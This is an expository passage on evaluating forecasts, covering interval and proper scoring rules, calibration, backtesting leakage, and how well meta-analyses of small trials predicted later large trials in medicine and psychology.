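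A forecaster can always get full coverage by making every interval enormous. The *interval score* removes that incentive by charging for width as well as for misses. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give the formula for an interval from l to h that should contain the result with probability 1 − α:

interval score = (h − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the result falls outside)

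Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each unit by which the result falls outside the interval adds 40 times as much to the score as a unit of width. On the log scale, the confidence interval in the table is 0.48 wide and misses the result by 0.02, which adds 0.80, for a score of 1.28. The interval with an assumed τ of 0.10 includes the result, so its score is just its width, 0.69. The interval that only just includes the result scores best, but with a single pair that is mostly luck.

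Forecasters often publish several intervals at different levels, such as 50%, 80% and 95%. The *weighted interval score* combines these intervals and the error of the median forecast into a single number. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) explains how to split this score into penalties for interval width, for predicting too high and for predicting too low. For forecasts based on pooled results, the last two penalties would show whether the errors fall mostly on one side.

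### Scores for probabilities

Many decisions depend on the probability of an event, such as a model crossing a risk threshold. A *scoring rule* turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a number, and most modern rules give penalties, so lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a rule as *proper* if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. In symbols, if a forecaster believes Q, then for any other forecast P

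S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q)

where the second entry is the distribution used to calculate the expected penalty. The rule is *strictly proper* if only the honest report achieves the minimum.

Not every natural-looking rule passes this test. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a large trial has a 70% chance of finding a benefit. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a benefit, 0 for none), reporting 70% has an expected penalty of 0.42, while reporting 100% has one of only 0.30. The rule encourages exaggeration. Squaring the difference solves the problem, because the expected penalty is then 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. The squared version is the *Brier score*:

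Brier = (p − y)²

The *logarithmic score* is minus the log of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, but the two penalize confident mistakes very differently. Someone who gives 99% to an event that fails to occur gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. Their logarithmic score is 4.6, on a scale with no maximum. If even one outcome occurs that the forecaster gave zero probability, the average logarithmic score is infinite. Bracher and colleagues note that an American influenza forecasting contest prevented this by capping the penalty at 10, and that the capped score is no longer proper.

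Simple accuracy, the share of events for which the forecaster gave the correct outcome a probability above 50%, is a weaker measure. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) classes it as proper but not strictly proper, meaning that an honest forecast gets the best expected score but a dishonest one can match it. For example, a forecaster who believes an event has a 51% chance of happening can report 99% without lowering their expected score.

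The score for a yes-or-no forecast does not reflect how far the result was from the threshold. For example, with τ at 0.10 and a normal distribution, the small colchicine trials imply a 94% chance that the large trials' ratio would be below 1. The ratio was 1.01, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.88 and its logarithmic score is 2.8. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25 and 0.69. If the ratio had been 0.99, a difference that would not matter to any patient, the Brier score of the 94% forecast would have been 0.004.

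The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, scores the whole forecast distribution and keeps the distance. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the result will be at most x, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{Y ≤ x})² dx

where 1{Y ≤ x} equals 1 if the result was at most x and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for "the result is at most x", added up over every possible threshold. The same quantity is the average distance between the result and random draws from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws. For a forecast that consists of a single number, it equals the absolute error. The colchicine forecast scores 0.17 with τ at 0.10 and 0.19 with τ at zero. The wider forecast does better because its centre was wrong.

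Even proper rules can rank forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of how many hospital beds patients will need. Forecast F has a mean of 60 and a wide spread, and G has a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. The actual number is 190. F does better on the logarithmic score because it gave slightly more probability to exactly 190. G does better on the weighted interval score because more of its distribution was near 190. A hospital that prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 118 beds under F and 128 under G, so G was more useful, though both were badly wrong. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such disagreements can persist even with unlimited data whenever none of the forecasts is perfect. The evaluator therefore has to choose a rule that suits the decision, preferably before seeing the scores.

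### Calibration and sharpness

Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues' *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (2004) calls a method *calibrated* if events it gives probability p occur with frequency p, and *sharp* if its prediction intervals are shorter on average than those of a naive method. Their 2007 paper, *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

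Calibration alone is a poor guide to usefulness. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but provides no information. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. She is less well calibrated, since one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but her forecast is more useful.

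The Brier score ranks these two forecasters correctly, with 0.0085 for the second and 0.0099 for the first. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a way of splitting the expected value of any proper score that shows why:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

*Discrimination* measures how well the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes, and *uncertainty* measures how hard the cases are to predict. Uncertainty is 0.0099 for both forecasters. The first has no miscalibration and no discrimination. The second loses 0.0005 to miscalibration and gains 0.0019 from discrimination. When forecasts come from pooled results, a shared publication bias damages calibration, while a forecaster who gives every new drug or model the same broad range has no discrimination.

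### Skill against a baseline

An error of 0.26 or a Brier score of 0.20 has little meaning by itself, because some targets are easier to predict than others. *Skill* compares the forecast with a simple alternative:

skill = 1 − (average score of the forecast / average score of the baseline)

A forecast's skill is 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it is only as good as the baseline, and negative if it is worse. Weather forecasters use the long-run frequency of each kind of weather as a baseline. For repeated AI evaluations, the usual baselines are *persistence*, which repeats the last result, and the *historical mean*, the average of all past results. For medical treatments, an obvious baseline is to predict no effect.

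For colchicine, the "no effect" baseline differs from the large-trial result by only 0.01 on the log scale, a much smaller error than that of the small-trial pool. For JAK inhibitors, a class of anti-inflammatory drugs in the same dataset, the small trials gave 0.70 and the large ones 0.67, so the pool's error is 0.04 and the baseline's is 0.40. Averaged over both, the pool's error is 0.15 and the baseline's is 0.21, a skill of 0.26. The skill is positive only if the comparison includes JAK inhibitors, and a dataset in which few treatments work will make the baseline look more accurate.

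Mixing questions of different difficulty also distorts unadjusted averages. If an event has a known base rate b, a forecaster who always predicts b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but only matches the base rate on the other questions averages about 0.125. One who only matches the base rate on the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the other questions averages about 0.10, a better score because lower is better. Anyone who cares about rare dangerous behaviour should therefore score those questions separately.

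### Backtesting and its traps

The most convincing test is to publish forecasts before the target evaluations and wait for the results, but this can take years. A *backtest* uses past results instead. The analyst picks a cut-off date, applies a forecasting rule to the data available on that date, and scores the forecasts against later results.

The colchicine comparison is not a true backtest, because nobody could have used the 0.78 to forecast RECOVERY, which reported in 2021. Cheema and colleagues searched for trials up to January 2023, and their reference list shows that several of the small trials appeared in 2022 or 2023. Across all treatments, Kim and colleagues found that only 112 of the 175 small trials came out in or before the year of the first large one. When they used only those trials, the average ratio of odds ratios moved further from 1, to 0.81. They suggest that researchers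 who run small trials after a large one may bring their methods and reporting into line with it. If so, including the later trials makes the pooled results look more predictive than they were.

*Leakage* occurs when information from after the cut-off gets into a backtest. Data revisions are one source. The energy company Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and Paleka and colleagues cite a finding that many databases no longer hold the original figures. AI evaluators may create the same problem when they re-score old models with a new version of a test, unless they keep the scores available to forecasters at the time.

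The choice of targets can also leak information about their outcomes. If a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to 100 can be scored in 2025, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that anyone could deduce the outcomes of at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, in a similar way. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been verified by the scoring date. Comparing pooled results with later studies raises a related problem, because a study abandoned early for lack of benefit may never produce a result.

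Leakage is hardest to prevent when the forecaster is itself a language model, because the model may have learned the outcomes in training. Developers publish a cut-off date for a model's knowledge, but Paleka and colleagues found these dates unreliable. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cut-off of October 2023. When told its cut-off was November 2023, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month, although they concede that it may have guessed. A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cut-off. Web search can also leak later information. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 still returned prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

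Choosing a forecasting rule after seeing the outcomes tends to overstate its accuracy, an effect called the winner's curse. If ten worthless rules each make ten independent yes-or-no forecasts with a 50% chance of being right, there is about a 43% chance that at least one rule gets eight or more right. The definitions of small and large trials can also be chosen after seeing the outcomes. Kim and colleagues set the boundary separately for each treatment, so a trial with 333 participants counted as large for convalescent plasma and one with 1,279 counted as small for colchicine. They did not register the analysis in advance, but they got similar results when they repeated it with a fixed threshold of 1,000 participants and with a split at the median. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) also tested more than one threshold, using 10,000 participants for its main analysis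 and 30,000 for another.

When forecast targets are correlated, the number of forecasts overstates the amount of independent evidence about their accuracy. The 25 pairs from Kim and colleagues cover only 16 treatments, and five pairs concern a single antibody combination, with some overlap between the groups of patients. Similarly, ten benchmark forecasts for one new AI model may all succeed or fail together, depending on whether the model is stronger than expected. The Diebold–Mariano test, the usual test for a difference between two forecasting methods, has no widely accepted extension for several related series of targets, according to Bracher and colleagues.

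When the answers to many questions are correlated, a test can also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 facing many questions about American politics in 2025. An honest forecaster would average over both possible winners of the presidential election. One who assumed that a particular candidate would win would have about an even chance of beating the honest forecaster on most of the questions. When many forecasters compete, the top scorer is therefore likely to be an overconfident one who happened to guess right. Testing over several separate periods, each with a new cut-off date, makes this strategy much less likely to succeed.

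Even without these problems, a test with few pairs can't distinguish good forecasts from mediocre ones. Suppose a method's 95% prediction intervals actually contain only 80% of results. With 20 independent pairs, the chance that at least 18 results fall inside is still about 20%, and with ten pairs the chance of at least nine is 38%.

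## Medicine: meta-analyses against later large trials

Medical researchers have compared several hundred pooled results with large trials of the same treatments. Their studies in the 1990s reached conflicting conclusions, mainly because they selected trials and defined agreement differently. Recent studies suggest, more narrowly, that small trials published before the first large one tend to overstate a treatment's benefit. The overstatement is a few per cent in some fields and seems to be much larger in others.

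### The dispute of the 1990s

In an early comparison, Villar and colleagues (1995) removed the largest trial from each of 30 Cochrane meta-analyses of care around childbirth, pooled the remaining trials, and checked whether the new average matched the removed trial. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.46 and 0.53. When the pooled result was positive, the large trial confirmed it 50% to 67% of the time. Some of the pooled trials may have come out after the large one, so this was not strictly a test of forecasting.

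LeLorier, Grégoire and colleagues (1997) ran a more realistic test in *Discrepancies between Meta-Analyses and Subsequent Large Randomized, Controlled Trials*. They searched four leading journals for trials published from 1991 to 1994 with at least 1,000 patients, then looked for earlier meta-analyses of the same treatment in similar patients. They found 12 trials and 19 meta-analyses that shared 40 outcomes, and counted a result as positive if it showed a statistically significant benefit.

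The published percentages imply that the meta-analyses were positive for 19 outcomes, 13 of which the large trials confirmed. The meta-analyses were not positive for the other 21 outcomes, and the large trials were also not positive for 14 of those. Positive forecasts were wrong 32% of the time and negative ones 33% of the time. Kappa was 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.64.

The errors went in both directions. A meta-analysis of only 394 patients found that low-dose aspirin in pregnancy clearly helped prevent poor fetal growth, but a trial with 9,364 patients did not confirm it. Another found that eating less salt had no significant effect on diastolic blood pressure, but a large trial then found a reduction. Of the 13 errors, seven were missed benefits like this one.

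In the same data, the meta-analyses and large trials agree much better if we compare the sizes of the effects. They differed significantly in only five of the 40 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about two. In 32 comparisons both estimates were in the same direction, and the two never showed significant effects in opposite directions. For example, the large trial of nitroglycerin after a heart attack also estimated a benefit, but the result was not significant.

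Cappelleri and colleagues (1996), in *Large trials vs meta-analysis of smaller trials*, had already reached a more favourable conclusion with this kind of test. They compared the large trials in published meta-analyses with the smaller ones. In 79 meta-analyses containing a trial of 1,000 or more patients, the results of the large and smaller trials agreed 90% of the time. In 61 meta-analyses containing a trial that counted as large because of its statistical power, they agreed 82% of the time. These figures come from calculations that allow for real differences between studies. Fixed-effect calculations, which do not, doubled the number of disagreements.

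Ioannidis, Cappelleri and Lau (1998), in *Issues in Comparisons between Meta-analyses and Large Trials*, examined why the two kinds of study disagreed. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) ranged from 0.22 to 0.72, depending on the definition of agreement. The correlation between the effects in meta-analyses and in large trials ranged from −0.12 to 0.76. When they counted only each trial's primary outcome, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.76. When they considered both the size of an effect and its uncertainty, large trials conflicted with meta-analyses 10% to 23% of the time.

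The two studies found similar rates of incompatibility between the pooled estimate and the later trial, with 12.5% for LeLorier and colleagues and 10% or 18% for Cappelleri and colleagues. The "one-third wrong" figure, which later papers often repeat, mostly counts pairs in which one result was significant and the other was not, so it greatly overstates how often the two results were incompatible.

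Large trials are also an imperfect standard. *Discrepancies among megatrials* compares 289 pairs of them that studied the same treatment and outcome in the same kind of patient. The estimates were statistically compatible in 73% of pairs, and kappa for agreement between their conclusions was 0.40, little better than the 0.35 that LeLorier and colleagues found for meta-analyses. Large trials may conflict more often partly because they are precise enough to reveal small real differences. Even so, their disagreement limits how reliably a meta-analysis can predict the next large trial.

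### False alarms and shrinking effects

Sivakumar and Peyton (2016), in *Poor agreement in significant findings between meta-analyses and subsequent large randomized trials*, made the same comparison for anaesthesia, surgery and critical care. They compared 18 trials of at least 1,000 patients, published since 2000, with earlier meta-analyses of the same 16 treatments. For each major outcome, they used the largest recent meta-analysis as the forecast. The meta-analysis and the trial agreed on whether the effect was statistically significant for 35 of 57 outcomes, but only about a quarter of the meta-analyses' significant findings were also significant in the trials.

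The table sets this study beside the one from 1997. The counts follow from the percentages in each paper.

| | LeLorier and colleagues | Sivakumar and Peyton |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes compared | 40 | 57 |
| Significant in the large trial | 20 (50%) | 10 (18%) |
| Positive forecasts confirmed | 13 of 19 (68%) | 5 of 22 (23%) |
| Negative forecasts confirmed | 14 of 21 (67%) | 30 of 35 (86%) |
| All forecasts correct | 27 (68%) | 35 (61%) |
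| Correct if every forecast were "not significant" | 20 (50%) | 47 (82%) |
| Kappa | 0.35 | 0.09 |

In the newer sample, always predicting no significant effect would have produced 10 errors, compared with the meta-analyses' 22. Much of the difference between the two studies comes from how often the treatments worked. The meta-analyses in the 1997 sample detected 65% of the effects that large trials later confirmed, and wrongly predicted an effect in 30% of the cases where the trials found none. If the newer meta-analyses had had the same detection and false-positive rates, only about 32% of their positive predictions would have been correct, because so few of the large trials found a significant effect. The actual figure was somewhat lower, at 23%.

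Low statistical power in the large trials doesn't explain the false alarms. Sivakumar and Peyton estimated that the trials and the meta-analyses had similar power, and the median trial had 4,482 patients, compared with 1,389 in the median meta-analysis.

Pereira and Ioannidis (2011), in *Statistically significant meta-analyses of clinical trials have modest credibility and inflated effects*, measured how far effect estimates fell in later trials. They began with 461 Cochrane meta-analyses whose pooled results were statistically significant in 2005. By 2010, 80 of these had gained new trials. With all effects expressed so that the 2005 odds ratios were above 1, the odds ratio in the new trials alone was a median of 0.85 times the old one. A meta-analysis with an odds ratio of 2.0 would typically be followed by new trials averaging about 1.7. For meta-analyses with fewer than 300 events, such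 as deaths or relapses, the median was 0.67, so an odds ratio of 2.0 would typically fall to about 1.3.

Even small new trials could produce this drop. The typical update added two trials with 577 participants in total. The drop was larger when the old pool had contained less evidence, but its size was unrelated to how much evidence the update added. The winner's curse predicts this pattern, because Pereira and Ioannidis had selected the pools for their significance. The effects would have shrunk somewhat even if researchers had published every trial.

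Most of these treatments still appeared to work. Only five of the 80 averages lost their significance when the new trials were added, and the evidence of some effect became stronger for 56. This is an easier test than the one Sivakumar and Peyton used, since the updated average still contains the old trials. It also covers a wider range of outcomes, including pain and laboratory measurements, which are easier to improve than rates of death or serious complications.

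### Mega-trials and COVID-19 trials

The largest recent comparison is *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, by Kastrati, Raeisi-Dehkordi and colleagues. They searched a public trial registry for mega-trials, which they defined as randomised trials with more than 10,000 participants, then looked for the most recent meta-analysis that included each one. Those meta-analyses also included mega-trials missing from the registry, which brought the total to 82. About three quarters of the mega-trials studied heart disease and related outcomes. For each question, the team pooled the mega-trials and the smaller trials separately and compared the two averages.

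The results of mega-trials and smaller trials did not differ overall. Across 35 comparisons of the main outcome, the ratio of odds ratios was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04), and the figures for deaths from any cause were the same. The difference was statistically significant in two of the 35 comparisons, about as many as chance alone would produce. In one, small trials of the heart drug ivabradine had suggested an 11% reduction in the odds of a major cardiovascular event, while the mega-trial's estimate was in the direction of harm. In the other, which compared newer anti-clotting drugs with clopidogrel, the mega-trials found the larger benefit.

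But only 133 of the 272 smaller trials in the main analysis could have served as a forecast, because the rest came out after the year of the first mega-trial on their question. With only the 133 included, the ratio was 1.05 (1.01 to 1.10). For deaths it was 1.03 (0.98 to 1.09), which is compatible with no difference.

Kastrati and colleagues divided the mega-trials' odds ratio by that of the smaller trials, while Kim and colleagues, studying COVID-19 treatments, divided the small trials' ratio by that of the large ones. So although the figures fall on opposite sides of 1, Kastrati's 1.05 and Kim's averages of 0.85 for all small trials and 0.81 for the early ones all mean that the larger trials found less benefit.

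The next table gives all the results in the form Kim and colleagues used, so values below 1 mean the small trials looked more favourable. It adds an intensive care study by Zhang, Xu and Ni (2013), *Small studies may overestimate the effect sizes in critical care meta-analyses*, which covered 317 trials in 27 meta-analyses.

| Comparison | Size of the small trials | All small trials | Early small trials only |
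|---|---|---|---|
| Kastrati and colleagues, main outcome | Median 1,639 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.03) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.99) |
| Kastrati and colleagues, deaths | Median 1,132 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.03) | 0.97 (0.92 to 1.02) |
| Kim and colleagues, all outcomes | Median 126 | 0.85 (0.76 to 0.95) | 0.81 (0.68 to 0.95) |
| Kim and colleagues, deaths | Not given separately | 0.90 (0.83 to 0.97) | Not given |
| Zhang and colleagues, deaths | Under 100 per group | 0.60 (0.53 to 0.68) | Not given |

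The studies use "small" very differently. The median small trial in the mega-trial study had 1,639 participants, more than the 1,374 in the median *large* trial of COVID-19 treatments. Kastrati and colleagues suggest that the good overall agreement they found may partly reflect the size of their smaller trials. Across the three studies, the gap widens as the small trials get smaller, but the studies also differ in diseases and methods, so size may not be the only reason.

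The COVID-19 average may be somewhat too extreme. One of its 25 comparisons tests an antibody treatment for preventing illness. In Kim and colleagues' table, 70 of 842 treated people in the large trial developed symptoms, compared with 13 of 841 in the control group. It's hard to believe that the antibodies made illness five times as likely, and the two groups may have been swapped. If so, the ratio for this pair changes from 0.13 to 3.7, and the small trial was much less favourable than the large one. The conclusion doesn't depend on this pair, because the average stayed between 0.83 and 0.89 when the team left out each comparison in turn. Still, the 0.90 for deaths is probably a safer estimate than 0.85.

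The exaggeration also varied between drugs. It was slight for anti-inflammatory and immune-modifying drugs (average ratio 0.97) and for antivirals and other anti-infective drugs (0.93), but large for a mixed group containing fluvoxamine, colchicine and convalescent plasma, which is plasma from recovered patients (0.78). Convalescent plasma had the most evidence of any treatment in the study, but pooling its many small trials did not remove their shared error. The 29 small trials suggested a 22% reduction in deaths (95% confidence interval 7% to 35%), while nine large trials suggested a 1% reduction, with an interval that included no effect.

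An exaggeration of 10% to 15% matters because many real benefits are no bigger. The large corticosteroid trial found an 11% reduction in deaths, enough to make corticosteroids one of the important treatments of the pandemic. An ineffective drug would have looked about as good if its small trials had exaggerated its benefit by 10% to 15%.

Using one of these ratios to correct forecasts in another field is clearly unsafe, and even within a field the ratio is only an average. Suppose early small trials of a new drug give an odds ratio of 0.80. Correcting for the exaggeration in the mega-trial study would move the forecast to 0.84, which is still a useful benefit. The early COVID-19 figure would move it to 0.99, or almost no effect, and the intensive-care figure would turn it into a forecast of serious harm.

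### Magnesium after a heart attack

In the 1980s and early 1990s, doctors hoped that intravenous magnesium might save heart attack patients by limiting damage to the heart muscle and preventing dangerous disturbances of rhythm. A meta-analysis of seven small studies, with 1,266 patients in total, found fewer deaths among those who received it, and so did LIMIT-2, a later trial with 2,316 patients. These patient numbers come from *Does magnesium therapy early in acute MI reduce mortality?* (2003), a review in a journal for family doctors. The LIMIT-2 team later reported that deaths from heart disease remained 21% lower in the magnesium group over a median of 2.7 years.

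The pooled result for magnesium seemed confirmed at that point, and LeLorier and colleagues listed it among the six topics on which meta-analyses and large trials agreed very well. But their search ended with trials published in December 1994, and ISIS-4 appeared in 1995. It had 58,050 patients, 25 times as many as LIMIT-2, and found no reduction in deaths at five weeks. If the search had run one year longer, magnesium would have been one of the study's most prominent examples of a meta-analysis failing to predict a large trial.

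Doctors largely abandoned the treatment but disagreed about why the trials conflicted. *When the magic stops*, an emergency medicine article on the episode, gives differences in timing as the most plausible reason that LIMIT-2 and ISIS-4 had different results. On this view, magnesium protects heart muscle when blood flow returns, so patients have to receive it before the blocked artery reopens. Many patients in ISIS-4 received it late. They also had a relatively low risk of dying, which left less room for benefit. If this explanation is right, the early pooled result was correct for early treatment, and ISIS-4 tested something different.

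A further trial, MAGIC, tested this idea by giving magnesium early to high-risk patients, and it also found no reduction in deaths. This makes the timing explanation much less convincing, although timing could still have mattered for some groups of patients.

The other main explanation is selective publication. According to Cochrane's summary of the magnesium evidence, some trials went unpublished after they produced unfavourable results, which would have made the original seven studies look better than the full set. Sterne and colleagues doubt that publication bias accounts for the whole gap. It also can't easily explain LIMIT-2, a single trial much larger than those that usually go unpublished. LIMIT-2's result may have been due to chance, or its patients may really have responded differently.

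Even after ISIS-4, the pooled result depended on the method of analysis. In the Cochrane review *Intravenous magnesium for acute myocardial infarction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2007) reviewed 26 trials with 73,363 patients, about 79% of them from ISIS-4. A fixed-effect analysis found no significant reduction in early deaths (odds ratio 0.99, confidence interval 0.94 to 1.04). A random-effects analysis of the same trials found a significant reduction in deaths, according to Skyscape's evidence summary.

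The weights explain how this is possible. The width of the fixed-effect interval implies that ISIS-4 had a standard error of roughly 0.03 on the log scale. A fixed-effect analysis therefore gives it as much weight as about 280 small trials with standard errors of 0.50. If the true effects vary between trials with a standard deviation of 0.30, a random-effects analysis gives it less weight than four such trials. A couple of dozen small trials can then outweigh it, even if a shared bias makes all their results too favourable. The random-effects average is the better forecast if the small trials differ because magnesium really works better in some settings, but the worse one if they differ because of selection, and an analyst can't tell which is true from the numbers alone.

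### Why early trials look better

The timing of a trial seems to matter as well as its size. Kastrati and colleagues compared small trials from before and after each mega-trial, and found that the later ones had odds ratios 10% higher, meaning less benefit (95% confidence interval 4% to 18%). In the COVID-19 data, early small trials were also more favourable than later small ones, with a ratio of 0.79 (0.68 to 0.93). Both comparisons are between small trials, so small size alone cannot explain the differences.

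This also changes the meaning of the overall 1.00 in the mega-trial study. The early small trials were about 5% more favourable than the mega-trials, and the later small trials seem to have been about 5% less favourable. These differences cancelled out in the average, so small trials looked like almost perfect forecasts of large ones.

Early results could look better than later ones for several reasons. Researchers with exciting findings may publish sooner, or may be the only ones who publish until a large trial makes the question important. Later researchers may follow the large trial's methods, as Kim and colleagues suggest. Medical care may also improve over time, so that a new treatment adds less. Comparisons of early and late trials can't separate these causes, but other evidence helps in judging how much each one matters.

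#### Selective publication

*Comparison of Large Versus Smaller Randomized Trials for Mental Health-Related Interventions* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Gilbody and colleagues, 2005) reports nine small trials in which risperidone, a drug for schizophrenia, halved the rate of treatment failure compared with older drugs, and one large trial that showed no difference. An updated review later included several previously unpublished small trials with negative results. The trials had also used different doses of the older drug, so publication bias was probably only part of the reason the results differed.

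Analysts often look for missing trials with a funnel plot, a graph of each study's effect against its precision. If small unfavourable studies are missing, one corner of the plot should be empty. But tests based on these plots found a problem in only two of the COVID-19 meta-analyses, even though the small trials were too favourable on average. The tests would have given forecasters little warning before the large trials.

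#### Trial quality

Small trials are often less rigorous. Zhang and colleagues found that 82% of the large intensive-care trials, but only 51% of the small ones, adequately concealed which treatment the next patient would receive. Without concealment, a doctor can steer healthier patients towards the new treatment. The large trials were also more likely to analyse all patients in their originally assigned groups (83% compared with 52%), which stops dropouts from distorting the result. Among the COVID-19 trials, the small ones had significantly more problems with missing outcome data and outcome measurement.

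The link between these weaknesses and exaggerated effects is less clear. Zhang and colleagues tested whether five measures of quality explained why some meta-analyses exaggerated effects more than others, and none did. In the mental health study, trials with adequate randomisation found smaller effects in six meta-analyses and larger effects in five. Some of this uncertainty may come from poor reporting, since a trial may have been properly randomised even if its report doesn't describe how. Quality probably contributes to the problem, but checking trials against a list of good methods would not reliably identify which meta-analyses later large trials will contradict.

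#### Different patients and different care

Large trials often recruit more varied patients than small ones, including people who are less ill. Cappelleri and colleagues found differences in baseline risk (the rate of events without treatment) in five of the 15 disagreements they examined. Differences in the protocol or the study explained another four, and potential publication bias explained only one. This is the best evidence that many failures come from applying pooled results to a different kind of patient or treatment.

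However, researchers looked for these explanations after they knew the results disagreed. Any two trials differ in some way, so a plausible reason is easy to find. The explanations would be stronger if the trials that agreed had been more alike, or if someone had predicted the disagreement from the difference in patients. For example, the timing explanation in the magnesium case sounded convincing until another trial tested it.

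Changes in other treatments raise the same difficulty. LeLorier and colleagues point out that the trials in a meta-analysis often span a decade or more, during which standard care can change. A drug could have saved lives in 1980 but add little benefit to the standard care of 1995.

Differences in patients and care can raise or lower the estimated benefit. In the mental health study, small trials of olanzapine, another schizophrenia drug, found no advantage over older drugs, while a large trial found half as many treatment failures with olanzapine. High doses of the older drug in the large trial may have contributed, since 53% of the patients taking it dropped out. Selection usually raises the estimated benefit, so it is a more natural explanation for an average exaggeration. Differences in patients and care better explain the errors that remain in both directions.

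#### Which large trials get noticed

The choice of large trials can make pooled results look worse than they are. Ioannidis, Cappelleri and Lau found more disagreements in studies that picked trials from influential journals, which may prefer results that overturn earlier evidence. LeLorier and colleagues took all their trials from four such journals. Starting from existing meta-analyses may create the opposite bias, because reviewers may have combined only trials that were already similar. Cappelleri, Kim and their colleagues worked this way, while Kastrati and colleagues began with a public trial registry. The two recent studies did not pick their large trials from a few influential journals, so a preference for surprising results at those journals is unlikely to explain the exaggeration they found.

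The decision to run a large trial is another form of selection. Sponsors may pay for one because the existing evidence is inconclusive or because early results look exciting. In the second case, the winner's curse would make the effect shrink in the large trial, even if every small trial were sound and published. Of the 12 trials that LeLorier and colleagues studied, only four had clearly started after the matching meta-analysis came out. Two of those four, on late clot-dissolving treatment and on nitroglycerin after a heart attack, failed to confirm the benefit their meta-analyses had reported.

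## Psychology and public policy: published averages against large replications

Psychologists have tested pooled results against multi-laboratory replications, in which many teams repeat one experiment with the same materials, publish their analysis plan before collecting data, and report the result whatever it is. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2019), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, matched 15 meta-analyses with replications of the same effects. The effect sizes differed significantly in 12 of the 15 pairs, and the meta-analytic effects were on average almost three times as large as the replication effects.

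Psychologists usually express an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Bayesian meta‐analysis*, reanalysed the 15 pairs and found that the pooled effects were 2.6 times as large as the replication effects. Their figures imply an average *d* of about 0.42 in the meta-analyses and 0.16 in the replications. The average person in the treated group scores higher than about 66% of the comparison group when *d* is 0.42, and higher than about 56% when it is 0.16. By the usual conversion, the gap of 0.26 in *d* corresponds to a ratio of odds ratios of about 0.63, close to the 0.60 for deaths in small intensive-care trials.

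All 15 meta-analyses found a significant effect, but only eight of the replications (53%) did. That is about the same as the 55% of individual claims that replicated in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. The samples differ, but a significant average does not seem to have predicted successful replication much better than a significant single study did.

The meta-analyses were better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, found a correlation of 0.72 between the pooled and replicated effects (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.90). They argue that there would have been no correlation if the earlier literature had consisted only of false positives. A reader of these meta-analyses could therefore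 have guessed fairly well which effects were larger, but would have badly overestimated most of them.

### Three ways to correct for missing studies

Kvarven and colleagues also tested whether statistical corrections could have removed the exaggeration in advance. The corrections all use the published effects and their standard errors, but are based on different assumptions about which results are missing.

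*Trim-and-fill* assumes that the full set of studies would be symmetrical on a funnel plot and that the missing studies had the lowest estimates. It removes the most favourable small studies until the rest are symmetrical around their average. It then puts the removed studies back, adds an invented mirror image of each on the unfavourable side, and averages the whole set.

Both assumptions can fail. According to the research-methods blog Data Colada, trim-and-fill generally fails to correct for real bias and can also adjust for bias that does not exist. For example, if journals reject results that are not statistically significant, many mildly favourable results will be missing as well as the very unfavourable ones.

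*Regression on the standard error* fits a line through the studies and extends it to a hypothetical study with no sampling error. The two common versions are

PET: yᵢ = b₀ + b₁sᵢ

PEESE: yᵢ = b₀ + b₁sᵢ²

where yᵢ is a study's effect and sᵢ its standard error. More precise studies get more weight, and b₀ is the corrected average. Suppose three studies with standard errors of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 report effects of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.65. Their fixed-effect average is 0.32. PET gives 0.05 and PEESE gives 0.20.

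PET suits a literature with no true effect. A result must then be about twice its standard error to reach significance, so the published effects rise in a roughly straight line with the standard error. If there is a real effect, large studies usually reach significance without luck, and the line flattens among the most precise studies, which PEESE allows for. The combined method, PET-PEESE, starts with PET and switches to PEESE if PET's b₀ differs significantly from zero.

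Both regressions assume that, without selection, small studies would report the same average effect as large ones. They will overcorrect if researchers use small samples for intensive treatments that work better. They can also give absurd results when there are few studies. Bartoš and colleagues applied PET to nine experiments by the psychologist Daryl Bem, who claimed that people can sense future events. The corrected effect was −0.18 and statistically significant, which would mean that participants were reliably wrong about the future. Because the effect was significant, the rule required switching to PEESE, which gave 0.02.

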